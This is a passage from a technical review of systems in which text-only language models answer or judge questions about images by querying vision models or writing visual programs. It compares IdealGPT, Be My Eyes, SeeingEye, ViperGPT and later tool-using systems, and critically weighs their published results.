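| Dataset | IdealGPT | GMC-VQA | GMC-VQA with displaced regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 59.25% |
| OK-VQA | 50.25% | 51.85% | 50.4% |
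| ST-VQA | 26.1% | 30.45% | 25.95% |

When the regions were displaced, GMC-VQA did about as well as IdealGPT on all three datasets. More conversations evidently helped only when they concerned the right part of the picture, which fits the earlier point about cropping. Extra rounds mattered less here, since GMC-VQA averaged between 1.1 and 2 rounds.

Zarei and colleagues graded all these answers with a text judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference without access to the image. A manual check of 300 verdicts found one partial mismatch, which further supports using text judges in the easy case.

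### Doubting the replies

The more recent *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the vision model's replies are mostly reliable. It introduces VisualNoiseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 questions for text-only models that must question a small vision model. The vision model answers each of the text-only model's questions several times. The text-only model receives one of those replies and the number of others that agreed with it, then decides whether to ask another question or answer the benchmark question.

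In one example, the question is where a woman is standing relative to a man. The vision model says she is behind him in three of five replies. A weak reasoner asks whether she is behind him, gets "yes" in four of five replies, and stops. A strong reasoner asks a different kind of question, is told that the two are walking arm in arm, and concludes that they must be side by side.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model, the best text-only model scored 67.7% on questions that also need outside knowledge. The vision model alone scored 25.3%, and people who questioned it without seeing the image scored 74.0%. People led the best text-only model by more on charts, where they scored 92.0% and it scored 60.6%.

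Nguyen and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates some of these differences. They kept only questions that the vision model got right in one to five of 11 attempts, which guarantees it a low score. At least one person also had to have solved each question without the image, which favours people. Comparisons between the text-only models are more reliable.

One of those comparisons is relevant to IdealGPT's stopping rule. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to track how likely each option is and to answer only when sufficiently certain. On chart questions, Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest reasoner overall, scored 60.6% with this prompt, up from 45.0% with a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 58.2% to 40.8%.

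## Conversations between a text-only reasoner and a vision model: Be My Eyes and SeeingEye

More rounds raised IdealGPT's accuracy, but each round also added questions, so the result couldn't show how much following up itself helped. Experiments on two systems from late 2025, Be My Eyes and SeeingEye, come closer to measuring this. Each system pairs a text-only language model with a small vision model, and its developers also tested it with the conversation cut to a single exchange. Both systems answer exam-style questions about images rather than judge another model's answers.

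### Be My Eyes: the reasoner starts with nothing

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its two models the perceiver and the reasoner. The perceiver is a vision-language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reasoner is a much larger language model that receives only text. In some tests it is DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, and in others it is GPT-4o with the images withheld, which the paper calls GPT-4.

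At the start, only the perceiver has the image, the question and the answer options. The reasoner opens with a scripted greeting that asks the perceiver to state the exact question and options and to describe the image in detail. Its instructions then tell it to gather as much information as it needs and to check details that bear on each option. The two models take turns until they reach the five-turn limit, and the perceiver then writes the final answer.

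Two features of this design matter for judging. The perceiver reads the question before it describes anything, so its first description is already conditioned on the question. The model that gives the final answer can see the image, so a developer who copied the design for evaluation would get a vision-capable judge advised by a text-only model, rather than a text-only judge.

In the paper's worked example, the question is which plant a botanical drawing shows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the grass family when working alone. As the perceiver, it described long, narrow leaves like blades of grass and suggested that the plant lived in or near water. GPT-4 correctly inferred from this habitat that the plant was a sedge. One description was enough, so the published exchange contains no follow-up question. The perceiver had inferred the deciding clue, the habitat, from the leaves and flowers.

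### Training the perceiver to hold a conversation

Huang and colleagues found that ordinary vision models sometimes abandoned their role or missed details when the instructions were complicated, so they fine-tuned the perceiver on artificial conversations. They did not train the reasoner. To make these conversations, they took charts, diagrams and figures from a large computer-generated collection and had GPT-4o write questions that required the image. GPT-4o answered each question from the text alone, answered it again with the image, and then played both perceiver and reasoner in up to eight conversations. Huang and colleagues treated its answer with the image as correct and kept a conversation that reached it. This produced 12,145 questions, each with one conversation.

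They discarded questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without the image, along with questions for which no conversation succeeded. They attribute most of the failed conversations to images too complex or abstract to convey in text. That is plausible, but GPT-4o's answer with the image may sometimes have been wrong, and a conversation that found the correct answer would then have counted as a failure. They don't report how many questions they discarded because every conversation failed, which would have shown roughly how often text fails to convey what an image shows, even after several attempts.

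The filter may also affect how the perceiver behaves. It kept only conversations that ended well, so the perceiver's training examples probably included few replies saying that it couldn't tell or that a shape was hard to describe. A judge needs such replies to identify claims that are still unresolved.

### One reply against several turns

Huang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. MMMU Pro is a harder version that adds answer options and removes questions that text-only models can answer. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about charts and diagrams, and MathVision contains problems from mathematics competitions.

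In the single-turn setting, the perceiver replies once and the reasoner then answers. The table compares this with the full conversation, using GPT-4 as the reasoner and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the perceiver. Since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the same model without and with images, the difference between their scores measures fairly cleanly how much the image helps that model. The last two rows give the share of this difference that the perceiver's text recovered. On MMMU, the full conversation gained 15.7 of a possible 19.4 points, or 81%. These shares are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

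| Setting | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the image | 48.9% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4 with one reply | 64.0% | 48.3% | 67.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4 with up to five turns | 64.6% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 36.4% |
| Share recovered with one reply | 78% | 69% | 105% | 29% |
| Share recovered with up to five turns | 81% | 75% | 108% | 53% |

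On the first three tests, the vision model's first reply accounts for 92% to 97% of the full conversation's gain over GPT-4 without the image. Later turns added 0.6, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.8 points on the four tests. Huang and colleagues call both fine-tuning and multi-turn communication crucial, which seems too strong for gains of this size.

The gains look larger as a share of the gap that remained after a single reply. On MMMU, GPT-4 was still 4.3 points behind GPT-4o after one reply, and the later turns closed about a seventh of that gap. They closed about a fifth of the remaining gap on MMMU Pro and a third on MathVision. Follow-up therefore found some of what the first description missed, but most of the gap remained.

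The single reply is already a conditioned description, so the gain from later turns can't come merely from telling the vision model what to look for. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of follow-up, because the reasoner gives the final answer after a single reply, while the perceiver gives it after the full conversation. A perceiver that looks at the image again before answering might catch a mistake that no question had exposed, or it might overrule good advice. Separating these effects would require the same model to give the final answer in both settings.

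Chance could also explain some of the difference. On a test of 1,000 questions, if the later turns changed the outcome of one question in ten and were as likely to hurt as to help, the score would typically move by about 1 point. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error. Scores rose on all four tests, which would happen by chance only one time in 16 if the tests were independent, but they aren't fully independent because MMMU Pro reuses questions from MMMU. The later turns most likely provide a small real benefit.

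### Why the text can seem to beat the image

A share above 100% is consistent with the information ceiling described earlier, because 100% is GPT-4o's score and the text comes from a different model, which may read some pictures better than GPT-4o does.

On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as GPT-4o before fine-tuning (65.1% to 65.6%), and after fine-tuning it scored 67.7% by itself. The full conversation with GPT-4 scored only 0.6 points higher than that, and the single-turn version scored slightly lower. The 108% therefore mostly reflects the perceiver's own ability, with very little contribution from GPT-4.

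On the other tests, the full conversation beat the fine-tuned perceiver by 10.0 points on MMMU, 9.3 on MMMU Pro and 6.0 on MathVision, so the reasoner clearly contributed. For MMMU and MMMU Pro, the share is a reasonable rough estimate of how much the text made up for the missing image. It is less reliable for MathVision, where seeing the image raised GPT-4o's score by only 7.6 points, so a change of 1 point moves the share by 13 percentage points.

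A similar problem affects the paper's main result, in which DeepSeek-R1 with a small perceiver outscored GPT-4o on three of the four tests. The largest lead was 12.1 points, on MathVision. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% on that test without the images, while GPT-4o scored 36.4% with them, so about half of the lead did not come from the perceiver. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a version of DeepSeek-R1 that accepts images to measure how much performance their method recovers.

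GPT-4o is also no longer a strong baseline. According to Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 leads that benchmark with 90.64%, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores are so high. Recovering 75% of GPT-4o's advantage does not show that a text-only judge would come as close to the best judges now available that can see images.

### What makes a good perceiver

A vision model's own score poorly predicts how much it will help a text-only model. Working alone on MMMU, InternVL3-8B scored 60.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.0%. But after both had the same fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 62.7% with InternVL3 as its perceiver and 64.6% with Qwen. On MathVista, InternVL3 was slightly worse alone, but GPT-4 scored 70.7% with it and 68.3% with Qwen. Anyone choosing a perception model for a judge would need to test the two together.

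Fine-tuning also helped the pair more than it helped the perceiver alone. On MathVision, the pair's score rose by 2.2 points while the perceiver's own score fell by 0.6. On MMMU, the pair gained 1.9 points and the perceiver 0.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improved communication. Those two results fit that conclusion, but on MathVista the perceiver's own score rose by 2.6 points, which accounts for most of the pair's 3.2-point gain.

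The training seems to carry over to other kinds of image. Lingshu-7B, a medical vision model, was fine-tuned on the same conversations about charts and diagrams, with no medical examples added. On the medical part of MMMU, GPT-4 scored 55.3% without images and 74.0% with Lingshu as its perceiver, while GPT-4o scored 78.0% with the images. Lingshu's text therefore closed about 82% of the gap between GPT-4 without images and GPT-4o with them, and about 68% on the medical part of MMMU Pro.

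### When the conversation misled the reasoner

Huang and colleagues grouped the MMMU Pro questions by which of three systems answered them correctly: the perceiver alone, GPT-4o with the image, and the full conversation. The two largest groups were the questions all three got right and the questions all three got wrong, which together made up more than half of the total. In the third-largest group, the perceiver was wrong on its own but the conversation produced the right answer.

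The fourth-largest group is the worrying one for judges, because GPT-4o was right when it saw the image but the conversation led to a wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 56.7% with the image and 49.9% when it had to rely on the perceiver, so this happened on at least 6.8% of all questions.

Huang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to errors of perception or communication, but they don't count the two separately. The difference would matter because a better question might have recovered a deciding fact that the perceiver left out, whereas asking again about something it reported falsely might only have produced the same falsehood. The conversation also got a small group of questions wrong that both models had answered correctly by themselves, and another small group right that both had missed.

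### SeeingEye: one description, revised on request

*SeeingEye*, released as a preprint in October 2025, also connects a text-only language model to a vision model, but the two pass a structured record back and forth instead of chatting. The vision model, called the translator, has 3 billion parameters in the main version, and the text-only reasoner has 8 billion. The record has three fields: a description of everything visible, the translator's confidence in it (low, medium or high), and the reasoner's feedback on what is missing.

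Each round contains two inner loops, one for each model:

1. The translator looks at the image and may call tools that read text, parse tables or describe particular regions. It updates the record after each step and then hands it over. Its instructions forbid it from answering the question, drawing conclusions or replacing an unreadable word with a guess.
2. The reasoner reads the record and the question. It can run Python code for calculations. It is supposed to answer only if it is at least 90% confident and its answer matches one of the options. Otherwise it requests the exact labels, regions or spatial relations that it needs.

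A request starts another round. The translator receives the old record with the feedback, looks at the image again and revises the record. The inner loops and the outer loop each have a limit of three iterations.

SeeingEye's division of labour is closer to a text judge's than Be My Eyes's is, because the text-only model always gives the final answer. The translator isn't supposed to hint at the answer, and the reasoner can stop early when it has enough information. But an early mistake may survive in the record, because the translator is instructed to build on what it wrote before.

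In SeeingEye's published format, the record holds nearly all the visual information in one description, written as sentences or a table. The reasoner can ask for changes to the description, but the record has no separate field for, say, the position of each object. This is simpler than the paper's account of the record as an object with separate parts that the reasoner can query. The paper credits much of the system's performance to this structure, but the evidence is indirect. On a small set of MMMU questions, SeeingEye scored 52.67%, compared with 46.77% for GPT-4o mini working with the image and tools in a different agent framework. The two systems differ in their models and framework as well as the record.

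Another result from the same set is more relevant to text judges. GPT-4o mini scored 54.29% as the reasoner in SeeingEye, where it received only text, which was higher than its score with the image in the other framework. The results do not include GPT-4o mini answering directly from the image, so the difference may only show that the other framework made the model worse.

### A ten-point gain that may not be real

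SeeingEye reports 34.21% accuracy with one round, 36.84% with up to two and 44.62% with up to three. The reported gain of 10.4 points is several times larger than any Be My Eyes got from extra turns. The paper presents it as strong evidence that visual reasoning needs repeated inquiry.

The paper's tables give conflicting labels for these numbers. One table lists the three scores under MMMU-Pro Vision, the version in which the model has to read the question from the image. In the main table, however, the full system scores 33.33% on the Vision version and 44.62% on the Standard version, which supplies the question as text.

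If all three scores come from the Standard version and only the heading is wrong, the gain is valid. If the first two come from the Vision version and the third from the Standard version, the scores are from different tests and can't be compared directly. The Vision score for three rounds would then be 33.33%, slightly below the score for one round.

The scores are somewhat suspicious. The second round adds 2.6 points and the third adds 7.8, although one would expect the reasoner to ask for the most important missing fact first. Also, 13 and 14 right answers out of 38 would give 34.21% and 36.84%, but no number of right answers out of 38 gives 44.62%. Some larger samples could produce all three figures, so this doesn't prove an error. But if the first two scores do come from 38 questions, the second round raised the number of right answers by only one.

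The project page for *SeeingEye* lists the work as under review at the EMNLP 2026 conference and mentions no correction. Until the developers release a correction or the results for individual questions, the ten-point gain is too uncertain to rely on.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from follow-up alone. The published prompt for the translator's first step doesn't contain the question, but the prompt for later rounds does. Unless the translator receives the question in some other way, it writes its first description without knowing the question, and some of the improvement in the second round would come from being told it.

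The extra rounds also cost money. On MMMU, SeeingEye scored 60.78% at an average of $0.0116 per question. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much larger model that processes the image directly, scored 60.67% at $0.0123, taking the best of three runs. If that price covers all three runs, one run costs about $0.004, roughly a third of SeeingEye's average. SeeingEye's output cost less, but its input cost nearly three times as much. A text judge that asks for several revisions could lose its cost advantage in the same way.

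### Which estimate to believe

The gain of 0.6 to 1.8 points in Be My Eyes is the better guide because it comes from four tests with consistent labels, and the perceiver knows the question in both settings. It suggests that when a competent vision model knows the question, one description captures most of what a conversation would.

SeeingEye could still gain more from each round than Be My Eyes. Its translator, unlike the perceiver in Be My Eyes, has tools to read text and re-examine regions, which may let the transcript contain more information, as cropping does. SeeingEye's vision model is also smaller, so its first description may leave more to find. IdealGPT, which also had a weak vision model, gained more from extra rounds than Be My Eyes did, possibly because follow-up questions help less when the first description is good.

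Neither result transfers directly to judging. An answer about a busy photograph may contain a dozen claims, far more than an exam question usually depends on, so follow-up questions could be more useful in judging. But a judge can show the perceiver the whole candidate answer at the start, so the first description can be better targeted than one based on an exam question.

### Looking for a cleaner test

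No published study from 2026 seems to repeat either experiment while changing only the number of turns. Several examine a related effect, but with models that can see the image.

*Train the Agent, Not the Expert* (2026), the closest in method, varied the maximum number of exchanges between a vision-language model and specialised visual tools from 2 to 12. Performance levelled off after about six turns for outlining the objects a phrase referred to, and after about eight for counting them. But with few turns the system often failed to finish. Stopping a system partway through a longer procedure makes extra turns look valuable, even if a system designed for one turn could have done the task. The same objection might apply to SeeingEye's one-round score.

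*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) controls the content more carefully. Fourteen of its conditions give a vision-language model the complete question and all the visual material, and vary only their arrangement or whether they arrive in one turn or several. This design can test whether spreading information over a conversation does harm, but not how much a follow-up question helps, because the simulated user releases prepared fragments and is instructed not to add facts.

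A follow-up from a text judge might improve the perceiver's reply just by making it look at the image again, whether or not the question is well chosen. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), experimenters swapped the image after a vision-language model had reasoned about it, then prompted the model to check again. In four comparisons, accuracy was higher when the prompt was an explicit request in a new user message than when it came in the middle of the model's own reply: 58.2% versus 46.6%, 67.5% versus 36.6%, 77.9% versus 61.3%, and 85.4% versus 34.1%. The markers that separate messages made almost no difference without a meaningful instruction.

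Earlier questions can have a similar effect. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that when a vision-language model received several questions about a scene together, the earlier ones directed more of its attention to the object that a later question was about. A perceiver that keeps the whole conversation in its input could benefit this way even if the judge wrote all its questions in advance.

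Longer conversations also have drawbacks. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) compared text-only models on the same kinds of problem in different formats. On one task, Mistral Small 24B scored 0.88 in the ordinary format, 0.79 in a plain multi-turn version and 0.30 in a full dialogue. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, 2026) found that vision language models often accumulate invented details as they build on their own earlier statements.

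One way to limit this is to let the vision model contribute less. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to answering short, objective questions about what is visible, while a text-only model plans the questions and combines the replies. For a judge, this would reduce the risk that the vision model endorses the candidate answer as a whole instead of reporting individual facts.

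Testing whether follow-up questions help a text judge would require three versions of a system, all with the same perceiver and with the text judge giving the verdict. In the first, the perceiver would describe the image once after reading the question and the candidate answer. In the second, it would then receive a standard request to look again and correct its description. In the third, the judge would choose its own follow-up questions, with the same limit on total text length. The difference between the second and third versions would measure what the judge's choice of questions adds.

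## Code that calls vision models: ViperGPT

In IdealGPT, Be My Eyes and SeeingEye, the language model receives visual facts as text and has to count, compare and combine them as it reasons. A visual program does this work by running code. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to turn each question about an image into a short Python program that calls vision models.

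Codex receives a documented interface followed by the question. The interface lists the available functions, explains what each one takes and returns, and gives some example programs, but leaves out the code behind the functions. Codex writes a new Python function, which then runs on the image. If q is the question, x the image, z the program and r the result, the two steps are

z = π(q) and r = φ(x, z),

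where π is the model that writes the program and φ is the Python interpreter together with the vision models. The image does not appear in the first step, so Codex writes the program from text alone.

One question in the paper is how many muffins each child can have "for it to be fair". The program finds and counts 8 muffins and 2 children, then divides to get 4.

### What the code can call

Most of the functions belong to a class called ImagePatch, which holds a rectangular piece of the image and its coordinates. A program starts with the whole image as one patch. When it finds an object, it gets smaller patches and can call the same functions on those.

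| Function | What it returns | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A list of patches, one for each object that matches a phrase | GLIP, an object detector |
| `exists` | True if `find` returns at least one patch | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | True if an object has a given property | X-VLM, which scores how well text fits an image |
| `simple_query` | A short answer to a question about the patch | BLIP-2 |
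| `compute_depth` | The patch's median depth, relative to the rest of the image | MiDaS, which estimates depth from one image |

Another function sends general-knowledge questions to GPT-3. Sorting patches, counting them and measuring the distance between them need only Python.

`exists` checks whether an object is in the image, while `verify_property` assumes the object is there and checks whether it has a given property. If GLIP mistook a pushchair for a cyclist, `verify_property` would still check whether the "cyclist" wears a helmet and return a result.

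### A program for the street photograph

The candidate answer in the running example was: "The cyclist beside the red car wears a helmet, and three people wait at the crossing." This invented program uses ViperGPT's functions to check it:

```
 1  def execute_command(image):
 2      street = ImagePatch(image)
 3      cyclists = street.find("cyclist")
 4      red_cars = street.find("red car")
 5      if len(cyclists) == 0 or len(red_cars) == 0:
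 6          return "undecided"
 7      cyclist = cyclists[0]
 8      red_cars.sort(key=lambda car: distance(car, cyclist))
 9      beside = distance(red_cars[0], cyclist) < cyclist.width
10      helmet = cyclist.verify_property("cyclist", "wearing a helmet")
11      waiting = 0
12      for person in street.find("pedestrian"):
13          if person.simple_query("Is this person waiting to cross?") == "yes":
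14              waiting += 1
15      return beside, helmet, waiting == 3
```

If the vision models make no mistakes, it runs like this:

- Line 1 names the function and gives it the photograph, and line 2 turns the whole photograph into a patch.
- Lines 3 and 4 call GLIP, which returns one cyclist and two red cars.
- Line 5 checks for empty lists. There are none, so the program skips line 6.
- Line 7 takes the only cyclist.
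- Line 8 sorts the cars by their distance from the cyclist. Suppose the gaps are 15 and 240 pixels, so the car 15 pixels away comes first.
- Line 9 compares that gap with the width of the cyclist's patch, say 80 pixels. Since 15 is less than 80, `beside` is true.
- Line 10 sends the cyclist's patch to X-VLM, which matches it to "wearing a helmet", so `helmet` is true.
- Line 11 starts a count at zero. Lines 12 to 14 go through the three pedestrians that GLIP finds. BLIP-2 answers "yes" for the two at the kerb and "no" for the one walking away, so the count ends at 2.
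- Line 15 returns true, true and false.

The judge can accept the first half of the answer and reject the second, as it did after the question loop.

If GLIP finds no cyclist, line 6 returns "undecided". Without that check, line 7 would crash. With it, the program can never reject an answer that mentions a nonexistent cyclist, because the list is empty whether there is no cyclist or GLIP missed one. If GLIP misses all the pedestrians, however, the count stays at 0 and the program rejects the claim, even if three people are waiting.

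An example in ViperGPT's documentation uses both kinds of fallback to answer whether there is a backpack to the right of a man. If the detector finds no man, the program sends the whole question to BLIP-2. If it finds a man but no backpack, the program answers "no". A judge that copied the second rule would reject correct answers whenever the detector missed an object.

Line 8 picks the nearer red car, so the second one doesn't cause an error. Unlike the judge in the car-door example, the program needs no follow-up question, but whoever writes it has to allow for two cars. The backpack program doesn't allow for a second man. According to its comment, the question implies there is only one, and the code takes the first match. A program written that way could pick the distant car and wrongly conclude that the cyclist isn't beside a red car.

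Line 9 is also imprecise because it measures distance on the flat image, where a car far down the street can appear right next to the cyclist. Comparing the two patches' depths would help. In line 13, a tight crop around a pedestrian may leave out the kerb and the crossing, so BLIP-2's answer would be a guess based on posture. ViperGPT's documentation advises asking about the whole image when a question involves a relation such as "next to" or "in front of".

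Surís and colleagues built ViperGPT to answer questions and locate objects, so using it as a judge is an adaptation. They did not test whether it could judge other models' answers. The closest later use is in programs that score how well generated images match their prompts.

### Results in 2023

Surís and colleagues compared ViperGPT with systems that had not been trained on the dataset being tested and with systems trained for the task. The RefCOCO scores measure how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, and the other scores measure accuracy.

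| Dataset | Task | ViperGPT | Best other system without task training | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Find the object a phrase describes | 72.0% | 58.6% (ReCLIP) | 94.0% (OFA) |
| RefCOCO+ | The same, without phrases about position | 67.0% | 60.5% (ReCLIP) | 91.7% (OFA) |
| GQA | Questions that take several steps | 48.1% | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 72.1% (CRF) |
| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 51.9% | 50.6% (Flamingo) | 58.8% (PromptCap) |
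| NExT-QA | Questions about events in videos | 60.0% | None reported | 63.1% (HiTeA) |

All these systems are now old, so the most interesting comparison now is between ViperGPT and the vision models it calls. GLIP alone scored 55.0% on RefCOCO, and ViperGPT's code appeared to add 17 points. BLIP-2 alone scored 44.7% on GQA, and the code added only 3.4 points.

### How much came from hand-written help

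ViperGPT's gain on RefCOCO was smaller when other researchers ran its published code. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen, 2024) reports a score of 60.5%, compared with the 72.0% originally reported. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo because Codex was no longer available, which may explain some of the difference.

That run still included 16 handwritten example programs for RefCOCO. They contained rules specific to the dataset, such as returning the whole person when a phrase describes clothing. Without the examples, the score fell to 46.7%, below the 55.0% reported for GLIP alone.

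When a program failed, the published code also had a fallback: it returned an average box on RefCOCO and passed the question to BLIP-2 on GQA. Some of ViperGPT's score on GQA may therefore come from BLIP-2 answering by itself. *PropTest* (2024) added automatic checks to visual programs and similarly found that more programs failed, so the system relied more on its fallback vision model. An evaluation of a judge built this way should report how many verdicts come from the fallback, because those verdicts aren't supported by the program's trace.

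Stanic and colleagues then built their own version with newer vision models. They gave the code-writing model ready-made functions for tasks such as finding the object to the left of another, and replaced the hand-written examples with successful programs the model had written itself. They also ran baselines without code, in which a vision model received the query directly for images and a language model answered from captions of the frames for videos.

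| Dataset | Without code | With code, full system |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 33.5% | 51.2% |
| RefCOCO+ | 31.7% | 45.7% |
| GQA | 40.1% | 33.4% |
| NExT-QA | 58.9% | 61.0% |

Code helped a lot with locating objects, but on GQA it did worse than asking the vision model directly. The NExT-QA scores are weak evidence about perception, because a language model given only the question and the answer options scored 53.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

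These results suggest that a judge should ask the vision model directly about simple claims and use code only for counts, positions and comparisons, because a program gives the system more ways to fail.

### When the system corrects itself

Stanic and colleagues tested two ways of recovering when a program failed to run. Showing the language model its code and the error message did not improve the results. Asking for a new program from scratch helped, and accuracy kept rising with more attempts. The model probably tended to repeat its mistake when the prompt included the faulty code.

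The other method was to lower the confidence required for a detection when the detector found nothing, then run the program again. This added 3.0 points on RefCOCO, 2.8 on RefCOCO+ and 1.0 on GQA. A judge should be careful with this method, since repeatedly lowering the threshold for detecting a cyclist, for example, may eventually produce a false detection.

Both methods start only when something visibly fails. In one case, the query was for the second person from the right, but the program sorted the people from left to right and took the second in the list. It ran without an error, so nothing prompted a correction.

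*VDebugger* (2024) looks for errors of this kind. It records each line of code as it runs, along with any changes to the variables. A critic model uses this record to locate likely mistakes, and a refiner model rewrites the code, so results from the image can change the program after its first run. The developers made training data by inserting errors into correct programs.

### Wrong programs and wrong replies

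A visual program can fail because the code is wrong or because a vision model returns something false. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) separates these causes in an experiment on its system, CASTER, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model. CASTER answered 93.8% of 20,000 test questions correctly. When the experimenters replaced the detector's output with the true objects, accuracy rose to 95.1%.

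Perfect detection therefore removed only 1.3 of the 6.2 points of error. The remaining 4.9 points, about four-fifths of the total, came from the programs. These figures show that the programs are the bottleneck, although the paper concludes at one point that perception is. The figures may understate perception errors, because a question on which both the program and the detector failed counts as a program error.

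In other studies, the vision models account for more of the errors. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, a similar system that writes programs in its own simplified format. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause of failure and affected 16% of the samples examined. NLVR is closer to judging than GQA, since the system decides whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. On that task, a better question-answering model could have raised accuracy by up to 24%.

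Two later groups inspected VisProg's errors by hand and found that most came from vision models. *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023) used 100 examples from GQA. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) used 100 from each of three datasets, including GQA, and found very few wrong programs. The change since 2022 could be due to a better language model writing the programs.

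The balance seems to depend on which component is weaker, so a developer would need to measure it for each judge. Vision errors and code errors also spread differently. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reran ViperGPT with newer code-writing models and found that a missed digit spoiled the later steps for that image, while an incorrect program reduced accuracy on one whole task to almost 0%. If a judge reuses a program for every claim about counting, one mistake in the code can affect all of those verdicts.

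### Code compared with a question loop

Code is better at exact operations. Once the detector has returned its boxes, Python counts and sorts them without error, whereas a language model reading a long transcript may miscount. But the count still depends on the detector, so if GLIP draws two boxes around one pedestrian, Python will count that pedestrian twice.

The program also leaves a record of every intermediate value. In the street example, a reader could see that the count was 2 and open the image patch of the person BLIP-2 labeled as not waiting. Surís and colleagues describe this record as fully faithful, because the program computes the answer from those values. The record is therefore more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, but it does not show which of BLIP-2's answers are wrong.

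The main disadvantage is that the plan is fixed before any reply arrives. If BLIP-2 replied that a pedestrian was directing traffic, a judge in a question loop could ask whether the other two were waiting for her signal. The program only checks whether the reply is "yes", so it would leave her out of the count without asking a follow-up question.

This limitation matters less when the follow-up questions all have the same form. For example, a two-line Python loop can check whether the door is open on each red car in the picture, however many there are.

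A system can also combine code with a question loop by writing a little code, reading the result and then writing more. It no longer follows a fixed plan, but it can still use Python to count exactly.

### Learning when to use tools

By 2025, developers were training models to choose visual tools. In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to answer questions about charts, using tools that could read text, mark points, draw reference lines and enlarge parts of a chart. They first trained the model on example tool calls that GPT-4o had planned in advance. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model received tool outputs as it worked and a reward only for its final answer.

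| Version of the model | Accuracy on 1,000 chart questions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.56% |
| After learning from examples | 45.67% |
| Reinforcement learning without visual tool outputs | 51.63% |
| Reinforcement learning with visual tool outputs | 59.39% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50.71% without tools, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.20%.

By the end of reinforcement learning, the model rarely used its tools. The average fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, so at most about 12% of the training questions involved a call. Training with tools gave a 7.8-point advantage over training without them. If the model called tools about as rarely on the test questions, tool outputs would have had to turn about two-thirds of the cases with calls from wrong to right to explain the whole advantage. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to read charts better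 while it practised with tools.

Su and colleagues interpret the drop as efficiency. That makes sense for a model that already has the image, but a text-only judge can't save calls in the same way because they are its only source of visual facts. Some reward models now learn to call tools too, and those that have the image can also choose between calling a tool and relying on the image directly.

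### Writing new tools from old ones

*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that search the web to answer questions about images. The agents have eight basic tools, including ones for cropping, locating objects, reading text, estimating depth and running Python on earlier tool outputs. Unlike ViperGPT, an agent can therefore write code after seeing some results.

ToolSmith adds new tools to this set. It collects questions the agent got wrong, picks out those where a tool seemed to be missing, and has a language model write that tool in Python. A new tool must run without an error and pass a code review by another language model before the agent can use it.

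On ten benchmarks that ToolSmith had not used to create tools, the additions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 26.6% to 27.9%, Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.3% to 34.3% and GPT-5's from 39.8% to 42.2%. All three models could see the images, and many questions depended on web searches, so the gains don't measure how well code can substitute for seeing an image.

The quality of the code-writing model mattered. On a benchmark called FVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55% with the basic tools, 58% with tools written by GPT-5 and 52% with tools it had written itself. Sun and colleagues found that some tools returned false information, and that agents sometimes used it even when a basic tool had returned a correct result. A judge could make the same mistake if it relied on a specialised tool just because the tool's description matched the claim.

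### Visual tool calling in 2026

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests visual tool calling in longer tasks. It tested 12 models on 258 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps with 511 tools. In each task, a simulated user sends several images over a conversation, and the model has to take information from them and act on it, for instance by adding the right products to a shopping cart. The models see the images themselves and act as assistants, not as judges.

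Claude 4.5 Opus did best, completing 48.8% of the tasks, though newer models may do better. In 53.0% of Opus's failures, it followed the right steps but took wrong information from an image. In another 23.5%, it failed to complete the main task at all. The most common visual mistake was identifying the wrong object, followed by misreading small text.

The pattern was different for small models. Failure to complete the main task accounted for 51% of failures in a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, but only 30% in one with 27 billion. In the larger model, visual mistakes were the largest group. This agrees with the mixed evidence on visual programs. As a model gets better at planning, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from misreading the image. The same would probably happen to a text judge with a strong language model, since its reasoning can improve while its perception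 model stays the same.

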